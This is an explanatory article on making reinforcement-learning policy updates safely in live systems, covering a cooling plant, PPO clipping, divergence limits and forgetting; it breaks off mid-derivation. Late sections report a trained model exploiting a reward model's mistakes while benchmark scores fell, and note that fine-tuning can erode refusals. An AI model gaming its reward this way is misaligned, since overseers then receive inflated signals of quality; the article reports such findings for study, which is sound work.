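# Safe policy updates in live systems: step size, update frequency and the speed of learning

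## How a policy is changed while it is in use

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever earned a higher score. Many of the field's best-known successes came in games, where a bad trial does no harm. A safe policy update makes the same kind of change, without causing harm, to a system that already serves people or runs equipment. Much of the subject concerns how large each change should be.

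### A cooling plant as the example

Large buildings are often cooled by a chiller plant, in which machines chill water, pumps send it round the building, and outdoor towers shed the heat. In most plants, fixed, hand-written rules set the temperatures, the flow rates and the number of machines running. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building-controls supplier Trane used a learning system to choose those settings at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the system read 50 sensor values and returned 12 settings. In three-month trials it used about 9% less energy than Trane's rules on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this as two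 live field experiments, not as a broad, lasting rollout.

The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. At the plant, the situation is the set of sensor readings and an action is one choice of settings. (For a chat assistant, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next piece of text.) The policy is usually a neural network, and a long list of numbers, its parameters θ, fixes how it behaves. After each action comes a reward, which at the plant is minus the energy used in those five minutes. The *return*, or performance, is the total reward that a policy is expected to collect:

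$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps in an episode (for example, a day), and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the weather, the crowds and the policy's own random choices, so a policy with a higher return can still do badly on a particular day.

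An action's *advantage* is how much better it is than the current policy's average action in the same situation, counting everything that follows from it. Later effects can outweigh the first one. Luo and colleagues found that their system sometimes made the water running between chillers and towers colder than the old rules did. The towers then used more power, but the chillers ran more efficiently and the plant used less overall. Suppose the policy's average action leads the plant to use 500 kilowatt-hours over the rest of an afternoon, and colder water leads it to use 480. The colder water then has an advantage of +20 kilowatt-hours.

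Learning makes actions with a positive advantage more probable. A *gradient step* does this by changing the parameters in the direction estimated to raise the return:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\alpha\,\hat{\nabla}_N J(\theta)$$

The term $\hat{\nabla}_N J(\theta)$ is the estimated slope of the return with respect to each parameter. The *step size* α multiplies that slope to set how far the parameters move, and the *batch size* $N$ is the number of recorded episodes used for the estimate. For example, a policy might have one parameter, the temperature of the chilled water, currently set to 6 °C. If the records suggest that each degree warmer saves 30 kilowatt-hours a day, a step size of 0.01 moves the setting to 6.3 °C, and a step size of 0.1 moves it to 9 °C. The slope was estimated from records at 6 °C, so it probably still holds at 6.3 °C. There are no data from 9 °C, and water that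 warm may no longer dry the air in the building.

### One cycle

*Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2019) describes the basic loop in three steps: collect episodes with the current policy, estimate the gradient, and change the parameters. A live system also needs a check and a deployment step.

1. Serve. The current policy runs the plant. Its actions have to vary a little, because records that hold only one action per situation carry no information about the others.
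2. Record. The system stores each situation, the action that followed and the reward.
3. Estimate the gradient from a batch of $N$ episodes.
4. Change the parameters, by one gradient step or by many.
5. Check the new policy before it controls anything.
6. Deploy it, which means putting it in service in place of the old one.

For the third stage, Papini and colleagues use a classic estimator called REINFORCE, which in slightly simplified form reads:

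$$\hat{\nabla}_N J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(G_i-b)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)$$

$G_i$ is the total reward of episode $i$, $b$ is a reference level such as the average total, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. The update raises the probability of every action in an episode if its total reward is above $b$, and lowers it if the total is below. This is crude because a good day at the plant includes some poor decisions, and the update makes those more likely too. Only averaging over many episodes separates the good decisions from the poor ones. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, $N$, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

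For the fifth stage, Luo and colleagues wrote what they call model unit tests. In one test, the chilled water was at 42 °F, and the trained network had to predict how energy use would change if the setting moved half a degree up or down. The test compared this prediction with what the engineers expected.

*Update* means the whole change from the policy in service to the one that replaces it. An update may contain many gradient steps, so fifty small steps in the same direction with no deployment between them amount to one large update.

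The cooling system ran a cycle like this every day, but it took no gradient steps on a policy. Instead, it trained networks to predict the energy use and sensor readings that would follow each action. It then scored about 100,000 candidate actions, discarded those likely to breach a limit, and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use after allowing a margin for uncertainty. Luo and colleagues preferred this search partly because it is hard to build a policy network whose outputs respect every limit at once. The system is therefore a good example of learning while in use, but its results are not evidence about how large a gradient step should be.

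### Learning without a simulator

In a simulator, only the final policy matters. The earlier ones can perform terribly, and often do. Papini and colleagues note that with most reinforcement-learning algorithms, performance rises and falls during learning, a problem known as policy oscillation. On a real system, every intermediate policy affects users or machinery.

A bad policy can also stop the learning. *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) studies a load balancer, a program that spreads incoming web requests over a group of servers. If its policy copes badly with a sudden change in traffic, requests can pile up faster than the servers clear them. The policy must then learn from records of an overloaded system, which contain little about how to run a healthy one.

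The policy in service produces the data for the next update. Data from the policy now in training are *on-policy*, and data from an earlier version are *stale*. The source of the data mattered at the cooling plant, where Luo and colleagues had less than a year of records from the old rules. Those rules almost always gave the same action in the same conditions. Networks trained on the records often predicted energy use from the weather and the load without using the actions, so they were useless for choosing an action even though their prediction error looked fine. The team came to favour data from its own system, which had used more varied settings.

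Such data arrive slowly, at about 300 records a day from one plant. The facility manager expected the new system to match the old rules within a few weeks, and the team had no accurate simulator to supply more data. The plant also kept changing as mineral scale built up in the chillers and technicians recalibrated sensors that had drifted.

All this makes it hard to check a new policy by trying it out. To compare their system with Trane's rules, Luo and colleagues alternated the two daily for three months, dropped the first two hours after each switch, and compared only hours with similar outside temperature and load. They could not test which of their own design changes had helped, because running two versions side by side for long enough was infeasible. If it takes three months to measure a 9% gain, an overnight test cannot show that today's policy is a fraction of a percent better than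 yesterday's. This is why a guarantee calculated in advance from the size of the update is appealing.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Papini and colleagues want to guarantee *monotonic improvement*, which means that $J(\theta_{k+1})\ge J(\theta_k)$ for every update $k$, so no new policy performs worse than the one before it. If the first policy was acceptable, all later ones are too. In practice the guarantee holds only with high probability, because the gradient is estimated from a finite batch.

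A looser requirement is that no policy perform worse than a fixed baseline, such as the old hand-written rules. Suppose the old rules score 100 and the learned policy has reached 120. An update that lowers the score to 110 violates monotonic improvement but stays above the baseline. The looser requirement allows some performance to be given up now for a better policy later, but users may lose gains they already had.

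Both requirements concern only the return, so they depend on the assumption that the reward accounts for all the harm a policy can do. Papini and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. It is false at the cooling plant, where the reward measures only energy use. The policy with the highest possible return would switch everything off, and each step towards an overheated building would count as an improvement.

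The remaining meaning of "safe" is therefore staying within limits on danger that are kept separate from the reward. Luo and colleagues worked with 59 limits on actions and 24 on later sensor readings. The limits on actions were absolute, since software can block a forbidden setting. Limits on readings were harder to enforce because they depend on a forecast of what an action will lead to. The team designed the system to respect them whenever the forecast was right, and tolerated small breaches. The limits were also difficult to write down, and some were so tight that Trane's own rules broke them too.

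Mao and colleagues enforced their limit with a fallback. In their test, with ten servers, a simple rule took over from the learned policy as soon as any queue passed 100 requests, and sent each request to the shortest queue until the queues had drained. Through three abrupt changes in workload, the longest queue stayed under 300 requests and response times stayed below 100 milliseconds. Without the fallback, the same kind of change made the system collapse. They had to add a penalty for each moment the fallback was active, because early in training the fallback earned better rewards than the untrained policy, and training would otherwise have encouraged the policy to breach the limit. The method needs a fallback known to be safe, and Mao and colleagues point out that a self-driving car has none.

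A policy can meet one of these requirements and fail another. The theory of step sizes is mostly about monotonic improvement. If the reward leaves out some harm, the only assurance a small step gives about that harm is that behaviour has not changed much.

### Evolutionary Operation

The idea of improving a system through small changes during normal use is older than modern reinforcement learning. Box (1957), who worked at Imperial Chemical Industries, wrote in *Evolutionary Operation* that a shortage of technical staff limited how fast industry could improve its processes. He proposed that plant personnel run experiments during production, so that a factory would produce information on how to improve the product along with the product itself.

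Roesler (2007), in *EVOPeration*, explains the procedure with an invented chemical plant. The operators pick two variables, temperature and reaction time, and run five settings: the present one and four close around it. The changes are small enough that the yield stays within its normal scatter. The first cycle through the five settings gives yields of 89, 87, 89, 88 and 90%, and the operators cannot tell from these which setting is best. After five cycles, or 25 batches, a setting one degree hotter and ten minutes longer has the highest average yield. That setting becomes the new centre and the procedure starts again. After four such rounds, or 100 batches, the plant has moved from 142 °C and six hours to 145 °C and six hours ten minutes, with an average yield of 96.6%.

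Smaller changes in the settings take more batches to evaluate. In Roesler's plant, the yields of single batches have a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. If each of two settings gets $n$ batches, the difference between their average yields has a standard error of $1.6\sqrt{2/n}$. For a true difference of one point to equal two standard errors, each setting needs about 20 batches. Halving the change in the settings roughly halves the difference in yield, at least some way from the optimum, so each setting then needs about 82 batches.

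Box's method carried no proof that a small change would do no damage. A textbook chapter that shares his title, *Evolutionary Operation*, describes the aim as "hopefully" no increase in faulty output. Separate danger limits were also awkward to add. *Constraint back-offs for safe, sufficient excitation* (2015) points out that some common ways of adding them guarantee only that the process respects the limits once the search has converged, so it may break them before then.

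A neural-network policy may have millions of parameters where Box's operators had two or three dials, but the bargain is much the same. The case for it has four parts:

1. Small steps protect a live system from bad updates.
2. Small steps slow learning.
3. More frequent updates can make up for the lost speed.
4. Better models can justify larger steps. These may be models of the system itself or *reward models*, which predict how people would rate an output and supply the reward in training.

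The third part depends on fresh data arriving as fast as the updates do, and the fourth depends on the model staying accurate for policies that nobody has run yet.

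## How the size of an update is measured

Engineers use four measures to limit the size of an update: the distance the parameters move, the change in probability of one recorded action, the difference between the whole distributions over actions before and after the update, and the change in observed behaviour. An update can be small by one measure and large by another. For example, an update that barely moves the parameters can still change what a system does, and one that multiplies a single action's probability by a hundred can leave nearly every decision unchanged.

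### Four measures

Distance in parameters, $\|\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta\|$, takes the least computation, and the step size controls it directly. But it depends on how the engineers represented the policy. If a one-parameter policy for chilled water stores its setting in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, the same change from 6 °C to 7 °C has length 1.8 instead of 1. In many neural networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output unchanged, but a step of a given length in those weights then has a different effect.

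The next two measures compare probabilities. Let μ be the policy that produced the data and π the changed policy. Suppose that, for one set of sensor readings, μ sets the water to 6, 7 or 8 °C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and π does so with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The *probability ratio* for an action is

$$r=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}$$

It is 0.71 for 6 °C, 2 for 7 °C and 1 for 8 °C, so the measured size of the update depends on which action the records happen to contain.

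*Total variation distance* (TV) takes all the actions together:

$$D_{\text{TV}}(\mu,\pi)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_a\left|\mu(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\right|$$

Here it is 0.2, because a fifth of the probability moved from 6 °C to 7 °C. If the two policies shared their random choices as far as possible, they would pick different settings one time in five. *KL divergence* also covers all the actions but weighs them differently:

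$$D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\log\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.097 in this example and 0.109 with the two policies exchanged, so the order matters. KL divergence grows without limit as π's probability of taking an action that μ sometimes took approaches zero. Pinsker's inequality, $D_{\text{TV}}^2\le\frac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}$, links it to total variation distance. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small total variation distance, but the reverse does not hold.

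Engineers measure changes in observed behaviour by running the new policy on a set of tests and recording differences in results such as energy used, questions answered correctly or harmful requests refused. This measure comes closest to what users care about, but it detects only the changes that someone thought to test for, and only once the new policy exists.

### How PPO limits the ratio

The most common way to limit an update is to limit the ratio. Schulman and colleagues introduced this method in 2017 in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that has since become standard for training language models. GRPO is a common variant of it. A language model's actions are *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model chooses them one at a time from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000.

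1. The current policy μ writes several responses to each prompt, and the system stores the probability of every token it chose.
2. Each response receives a reward. The estimated advantage $\hat{A}$ of all its tokens is that reward minus the average reward of the responses to the same prompt.
3. The training program takes a gradient step and computes each token's ratio $r$ under the changed policy.
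4. For the next step, each token contributes $\min\left(r\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat{A}\right)$ to the quantity that training maximises. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearest end of it. A typical ε is 0.2, which makes the interval 0.8 to 1.2.
5. If $\hat{A}$ is positive and $r$ has passed 1.2, the contribution is $1.2\hat{A}$ whatever $r$ does next. A constant has no slope, so the token drops out of the gradient. A token with a negative $\hat{A}$ drops out once $r$ falls below 0.8.
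6. After a few such steps the system discards the responses, and the changed policy writes new ones.

Clipping only removes a token's contribution to the gradient. At the first gradient step every ratio is close to 1, so clipping cannot limit the size of that step. Tokens also share parameters, so the gradients from other tokens can still move a clipped token's ratio further outside the clipping range.

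Total variation distance equals the average of $\frac{1}{2}|r-1|$ over actions drawn from μ, where $r$ is the ratio. In the chilled-water example, the average of $|r-1|$ is 0.7 × 0.29 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.4, and half of that is 0.2. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, therefore describe PPO as limiting a noisy, single-sample estimate of total variation distance. They argue that the noise does little harm when there are few actions but a lot when there are 100,000, most of them very improbable.

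In their example, one token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, far above the limit of 1.2, although only about 0.01 of the probability has moved. PPO would have stopped raising this token's probability at 0.00012. If every round of fresh data raised it exactly to the limit, it would take 26 rounds to reach 0.01. Another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.81, just inside the interval, so PPO allows the change although the model's most likely token has lost 0.19 of the probability.

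### A limit on the probability moved

Qi and colleagues propose DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization), which keeps PPO's structure but changes the test for dropping a token from the gradient. DPPO drops a token only when the update is pushing its probability further from the old value, rather than back towards it, and the divergence between the old and new distributions exceeds a threshold δ.

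Storing the full distribution for every token would take too much memory, so the usual version of DPPO treats each choice as having two outcomes, the recorded token and everything else. Total variation distance then reduces to $|\mu(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)|$. The table applies the PPO and DPPO limits to the two changes above and to a third, in which a token's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.00001. The last three columns show whether each limit allows the change.

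| Change in probability | Ratio | TV | KL | PPO, ε = 0.2 | DPPO, TV limit 0.15 | DPPO, KL limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.009 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.190 | 0.181 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.01 to 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.059 | No | Yes | No |

The two versions of DPPO differ in how they treat a policy that almost stops taking an action it used to take once in a hundred times. The version that limits KL divergence takes this change into account, but the version that limits total variation distance does not.

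The two-outcome shortcut can underestimate the true divergence but never overestimate it. If the recorded token's probability stays at 0.5 while 0.4 of the probability moves from one unrecorded token to another, the shortcut gives zero, but the true total variation distance is 0.4. Qi and colleagues also tried a version that tracks the 20 most probable tokens separately. In one training run, those 20 held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps, so this version misses very little. Training with it worked no better than training with the two-outcome version.

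### What happened in training

Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 1,460 mathematics problems. The model could already solve each problem some of the time, so a stable method should eventually train it to solve all of them. Each round used 64 problems, eight responses to each and four gradient steps. DPPO, with the limits in the table, came close to a perfect score. Two methods with no limit on the ratio or the divergence improved for a while and then collapsed. Step sizes in this kind of training are already around 0.000001, so small parameter steps alone did not keep the policy stable.

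This is partly because one set of parameters can produce two policies. A language model usually generates responses in one program and is trained in another. The programs round numbers differently, so the same parameters give slightly different probabilities in each, and the gap can grow during training. The distance between parameters doesn't measure this gap, because the parameters are identical. MiniRL also collapsed. It clips ratios as PPO does, but recomputes the old probabilities in the training program instead of using those from the program that generated the responses. DPPO collapsed too when Qi and colleagues made the same substitution.

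They then looked for the updates that made training unstable. Starting from a method with no limit, they blocked only updates that would further lower the probability of a token from a below-average response after that probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. Blocking these updates, which were at most 0.5% of the total, was enough to keep training stable. When the threshold was raised to 0.8, training was no longer stable. This result is only weak evidence for DPPO's measure over PPO's. If a token's probability has fallen by at least 0.5, the ratio of its new probability to its old one is at most 0.5, so ordinary clipping would block these updates too, provided it used the right old probabilities.

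The stronger argument against ratio limits is that they slow learning. When Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with clipping switched off for tokens with a probability below 0.1, the model learned substantially faster. In a separate run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the tokens that clipping blocked most often included digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus", which a model needs to change the course of an argument.

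Finally, they compared methods in five larger set-ups, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters and about 13,000 mathematics problems. The baseline was GRPO with ratio limits of 0.8 and 1.27. In all five, DPPO's scores on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose faster and finished higher than the baseline's, and in one the baseline collapsed.

In four of the five set-ups, DPPO's total variation limit was 0.2, not 0.15, which would have allowed the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 that Qi and colleagues use to show PPO's weakness. A 20% fall in a probability can never exceed 0.2, so this version of DPPO was never stricter than the baseline about falling probabilities. It was stricter about rising probabilities only for tokens that started between about 0.74 and 0.80. Its advantage must therefore have come almost entirely from letting improbable tokens change more.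 The version with a KL limit of 0.05 is stricter than the baseline about common tokens, since it stops a token at 0.99 from falling below about 0.92. It also beat the baseline, but the runs do not show how much of that was due to the strictness.

### More room for rare tokens

Other researchers had already suspected that ratio limits were too tight for rare tokens. In 2025 Yu and colleagues published a training recipe called DAPO, which included a change they called Clip-Higher. It raised the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and left the lower limit at 0.8. This helps rare tokens only slightly, because raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 takes 19 rounds instead of 26.

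*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why no fixed limit on the ratio can do much better. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.08 can gain at most 0.016. Letting it gain 0.4 would need an upper limit of about 6, which would not restrict increases for a token at 0.8, since its probability cannot exceed 1. The paper's method starts from a limit on divergence and calculates the lowest and highest ratio that it permits for a token of each probability. With a KL limit of 0.05, a token at 0.0001 can rise to about 0.05 in one round, a ratio of nearly 500.

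For total variation distance, the permitted range is $1\pm\delta/\mu(a\mid s)$. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the same range by rewriting DPPO's two-outcome rule. BandPO and DPPO therefore set the same limits when they use the same divergence and threshold.

Li and colleagues compared three kinds of limit on four models. The figures are the average percentage of correct answers on three sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each problem.

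| Model | Symmetric ratio limits | Clip-Higher | BandPO, KL limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 |

Clip-Higher helped three of the four models, which is fair evidence that the usual upper limit had been holding learning back. When Qi and colleagues removed only the upper limit for rare tokens, however, learning sped up only a little. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but the policy then settled on too few kinds of response and its scores dropped. Removing both limits worked best.

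BandPO's lead over Clip-Higher is smaller and depends on the KL limit. With limits of 0.03 and 0.10, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 20.4 and 20.3, no better than with Clip-Higher. Li and colleagues also loosened BandPO's limits on common tokens to match Clip-Higher's, and the average score fell for all four models, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. This is some evidence that tighter limits on common tokens also help, which the DPPO runs could not show.

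Yao and colleagues accept the limit on probability moved but object to enforcing it with a switch. In DPPO a token just inside the limit gets the full push and a token just outside gets none, so nothing brings it back. Their method, DRPO, multiplies the push by a weight. When an update is moving a probability away from its old value, the weight is

$$w=1-\frac{|\pi(a\mid s)-\mu(a\mid s)|}{\delta}$$

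With δ = 0.2, a token that has moved by 0.1 gets half the push, a token at 0.2 gets none, and a token at 0.3 gets half the push in the opposite direction. DRPO matched or beat the best of the other methods in all six set-ups. Training with no limit did well in some of them, but performance declined in three; in one of these, accuracy fell from 0.25 to 0.17. The DPPO and DRPO papers share four authors, so only BandPO comes from a separate group. All three papers rely mostly on mathematics problems with checkable answers, where an unhelpful update lowers accuracy somewhat but harms nobody.

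### Small changes in parameters, large changes in behaviour

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a particular task, can weaken the model's refusal of harmful requests even when the new training data are harmless. It therefore provides a test of distance in parameters as a safety measure. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) attributes much of this loss to poor choices in the training procedure. Better choices of step size, batch size and number of gradient steps cut the share of unsafe responses to adversarial prompts from 16% to about 5%. These figures come from keyword matching, a crude way to judge whether a response is harmful.

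*DataRx* (2026) similarly reports that raising the step size tenfold, from 0.00002 to 0.0002, made the loss of safety substantially larger on most tasks in all three models tested (Llama3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral). The larger step size also generally made the models better at the task itself. Mistral, which had the weakest safeguards to begin with, lost a good deal of safety even at the smaller step size, so a step size that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another.

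An update's effect on safety depends on its direction as well as its size. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) finds that the direction in parameter space that improves a task conflicts with the direction that preserves refusals, so two updates of equal length can have opposite effects on safety. The paper treats this conflict as inherent, which *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* denies. The 5% of responses that remain unsafe don't settle the question, because the abstract gives no figure for the models before fine-tuning.

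### KL divergence and forgetting

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This is one of the more likely ways for an update to a live system to do harm, because users depend on many abilities that the new training data doesn't cover. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measure of the update that would predict how much a model forgets.

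One experiment used a network small enough to train many times. The network first learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits and to recognise items of clothing in images. It was then trained further on the digits alone, and the experiment measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. In the digit task, the network could answer with any even digit for an even image, so many different policies were equally correct. The experiment could therefore compare updates that taught the same skill but changed the policy by different amounts.

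For each measure, they fitted a curve that predicted forgetting and recorded R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explained.

| Measure of the update | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, old policy first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, new policy first | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Distance in parameters (three versions) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in the network's internal activity (two versions) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

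The size of a parameter change was a poor predictor of forgetting, since some large changes caused none and some small ones did. KL divergence predicted forgetting much better, even though Shenfeld and colleagues computed it only on the new task. This makes it practical for a live system, where there may be too many old tasks to list.

This correlation could have some other cause, so they also worked out which set of correct labels would teach the digit task with the least KL divergence, and trained a network on those labels. It forgot less than any other network they tried, including the ones trained by reinforcement learning. Networks trained on an arbitrary choice of correct labels forgot much more.

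The same pattern appeared in larger models. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning on the model's own responses left its older abilities almost intact, while training on supplied answers weakened them. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning reweights responses the model already gives, so among the many ways to succeed at a task it tends to find one close to the old policy.

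For the language models the curve fit less well, with an R² of 0.71, so it left 29% of the variation in forgetting unexplained. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why KL divergence on one task should predict forgetting on others, or whether it does so in the largest models. One plausible reason it predicted forgetting better than total variation distance did is that KL divergence rises sharply when a policy nearly stops doing something it used to do, as in the earlier table.

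### Choosing a measure

The evidence favours limiting the divergence between whole distributions over actions, measured from the policy that produced the data. Parameter distance and step size are still useful controls, since a smaller step usually means a smaller divergence, but the relationship varies between models, so the divergence itself has to be measured. KL divergence is a better choice than total variation distance where a system has rare abilities worth keeping. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of at most 0.05 in a given situation also keeps the total variation distance there to 0.16 or less. This limit requires the full KL divergence, because the two-outcome shortcut may underestimate it.

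Both divergences treat actions as labels and take no account of their consequences. A controller that always sets the water to 6.0 °C and one that always sets it to 6.1 °C never choose the same action, so the total variation distance between them is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, yet nobody in the building would notice the difference. It is more dangerous when a small measured change has serious consequences. Suppose the token rising from 0.0001 to 0.01 is part of a command that deletes a customer's files. The change in total variation distance is tiny, but the policy now issues the command a hundred times as often. A ratio limit would have stopped training from pushing that token much above 0.00012 in one round. Qi and colleagues treat this strictness about rare tokens as a defect, which it probably is for mathematics problems, but some rare actions on a live system should stay rare.

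A small average can also hide a large change. If a policy behaves exactly as before in 999 situations out of 1,000 and completely differently in the other one, the average total variation distance is 0.001. Small differences can also add up within a single response, which is why Qi and colleagues derive a separate bound for long responses. Limiting each update also does not limit the total change over many updates. In one of their runs, DPPO trained a model against a reward model, and the predicted reward rose from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450, while the model's scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark of open-ended answers, fell. The policy had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which only a test of its behaviour revealed.

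Behavioural tests are therefore needed before deployment, whatever limit training used, but they are poor at detecting rare failures. If a new policy passes 3,000 independent trials without failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If an action must never happen, blocking it in software, as Luo and colleagues did with forbidden settings at the cooling plant, is safer than relying on any measure of how far the policy has moved.

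## When a small step is guaranteed to improve the policy

An engineer who knows the gradient and the advantages exactly can calculate how far a policy can move before its return might fall. Real data give only estimates, which require extra caution, but the exact case shows where the guarantee comes from.

As before, μ is the old policy, which produced the data, and π is the new one. Episodes now never end, but the discount γ is below 1, so rewards between 0 and 1 add up to a return of at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Researchers call this bound the effective horizon. It is 10 decisions at a discount of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. At the cooling plant, with a decision every five minutes, 10 decisions take 50 minutes and 100 take a little over eight hours.

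### The performance difference identity

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula for the difference in return between any two policies:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}A_\mu(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The average is over episodes run by the new policy, but the advantages $A_\mu$ are relative to the old one.

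To prove this, let $V_\mu(s)$ be the old policy's expected return from situation $s$ onwards. The advantage of an action is then the average of $r_t+\gamma V_\mu(s_{t+1})-V_\mu(s_t)$. In the discounted sum of these terms over an episode, every $V_\mu$ cancels except the first, which leaves the new policy's total discounted reward minus $V_\mu(s_0)$. The average of $V_\mu(s_0)$ is the old policy's return.

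If the new policy's average advantage is zero or more in every situation, its return cannot be lower than the old policy's, however large the update. An engineer who knew every advantage and could set the policy separately in each situation would therefore not need small steps. She could switch to the best action everywhere, a method known as policy iteration. This isn't possible with a neural network, because situations share parameters and a change that helps in one can hurt in another. Errors in the advantages can also lead to changes that hurt in some situations. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) describes how performance usually rises quickly at first, then gets stuck or oscillates, when the full step is taken with approximate advantages.

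If a new policy does worse than the old one in some situations, its overall performance depends on how often it meets them, which the old data don't show. Suppose a new policy for the cooling plant runs fewer chillers. In normal conditions, each of its decisions saves 1 kilowatt-hour compared with the old policy. When the building is short of cooling, each decision uses 20 more, because the new policy starts the extra chillers in a poor order. Under the old policy, the building was short of cooling 1% of the time, so the average saving estimated from the old data is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.79 kilowatt-hours per decision. But running fewer chillers makes shortages more common. If they now occur 10% of the time, the true average saving is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so the new policy uses more energy than the old one.

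The engineer could measure the new frequencies by running the new policy, but she wanted to avoid that risk. Metelli and colleagues add that running every candidate policy would take a lot of resources.

### Why old data can stand in for new

The records do allow her to calculate a *predicted gain*, which uses the old policy's situations in place of the new one's:

$$\Delta_\mu(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\mu}\left[\bar{A}(s)\right]$$

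Here $\bar{A}(s)$ is the new policy's average advantage in situation $s$, and $d_\mu$ is the share of time that the old policy spends in each situation, with later times counting for less. Replacing $d_\mu$ with $d_\pi$, the new policy's shares, would give the true gain. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, point out that the predicted and true gains have the same slope at the old policy. A small enough step that raises the predicted gain therefore also raises the true gain, but the equal slopes alone don't determine how small the step must be.

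The missing piece is a limit on how far $d_\pi$ can be from $d_\mu$. If the total variation distance is at most 0.01 in every situation, two policies that share their random choices as far as possible differ at most one time in a hundred. The chance that they have parted ways is at most 10% after ten decisions and 63% after a hundred. Metelli and colleagues prove a version that needs only the average distance over the old policy's situations, $\bar{D}_{\text{TV}}$, which existing data can supply:

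$$D_{\text{TV}}(d_\pi,d_\mu)\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar{D}_{\text{TV}}$$

The factor is 9 at a discount of 0.9 and 99 at a discount of 0.99, so small differences in behaviour matter far more when the horizon is long.

### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford used this idea to find an explicit safe step. Their method, conservative policy iteration, starts by finding a policy $\pi^+$ that usually, though not always, chooses better actions than the old one. It then mixes a little of $\pi^+$ into the old policy:

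$$\pi=(1-a)\,\mu+a\,\pi^+$$

The mixing weight $a$ is the probability that a decision comes from $\pi^+$. It has no subscript, which distinguishes it from the action $a_t$. The guarantee follows in four steps.

1. The old policy's average advantage over itself is zero. The mixture's average advantage in any situation is therefore $a$ times that of $\pi^+$.
2. The probability that the mixture has made at least one decision from $\pi^+$ before step $t$ is $1-(1-a)^t$. If it has made none, it is in a situation that the old policy would have reached in the same way.
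3. If it has made at least one, nothing is known about the situation, so the proof assumes the worst. Let $A_{\max}$ be the largest average advantage of $\pi^+$ in any situation, ignoring its sign. The old data can then be wrong about $\pi^+$ by up to $2A_{\max}$.
4. Adding up over all steps, and simplifying in a way that slightly weakens the result, gives

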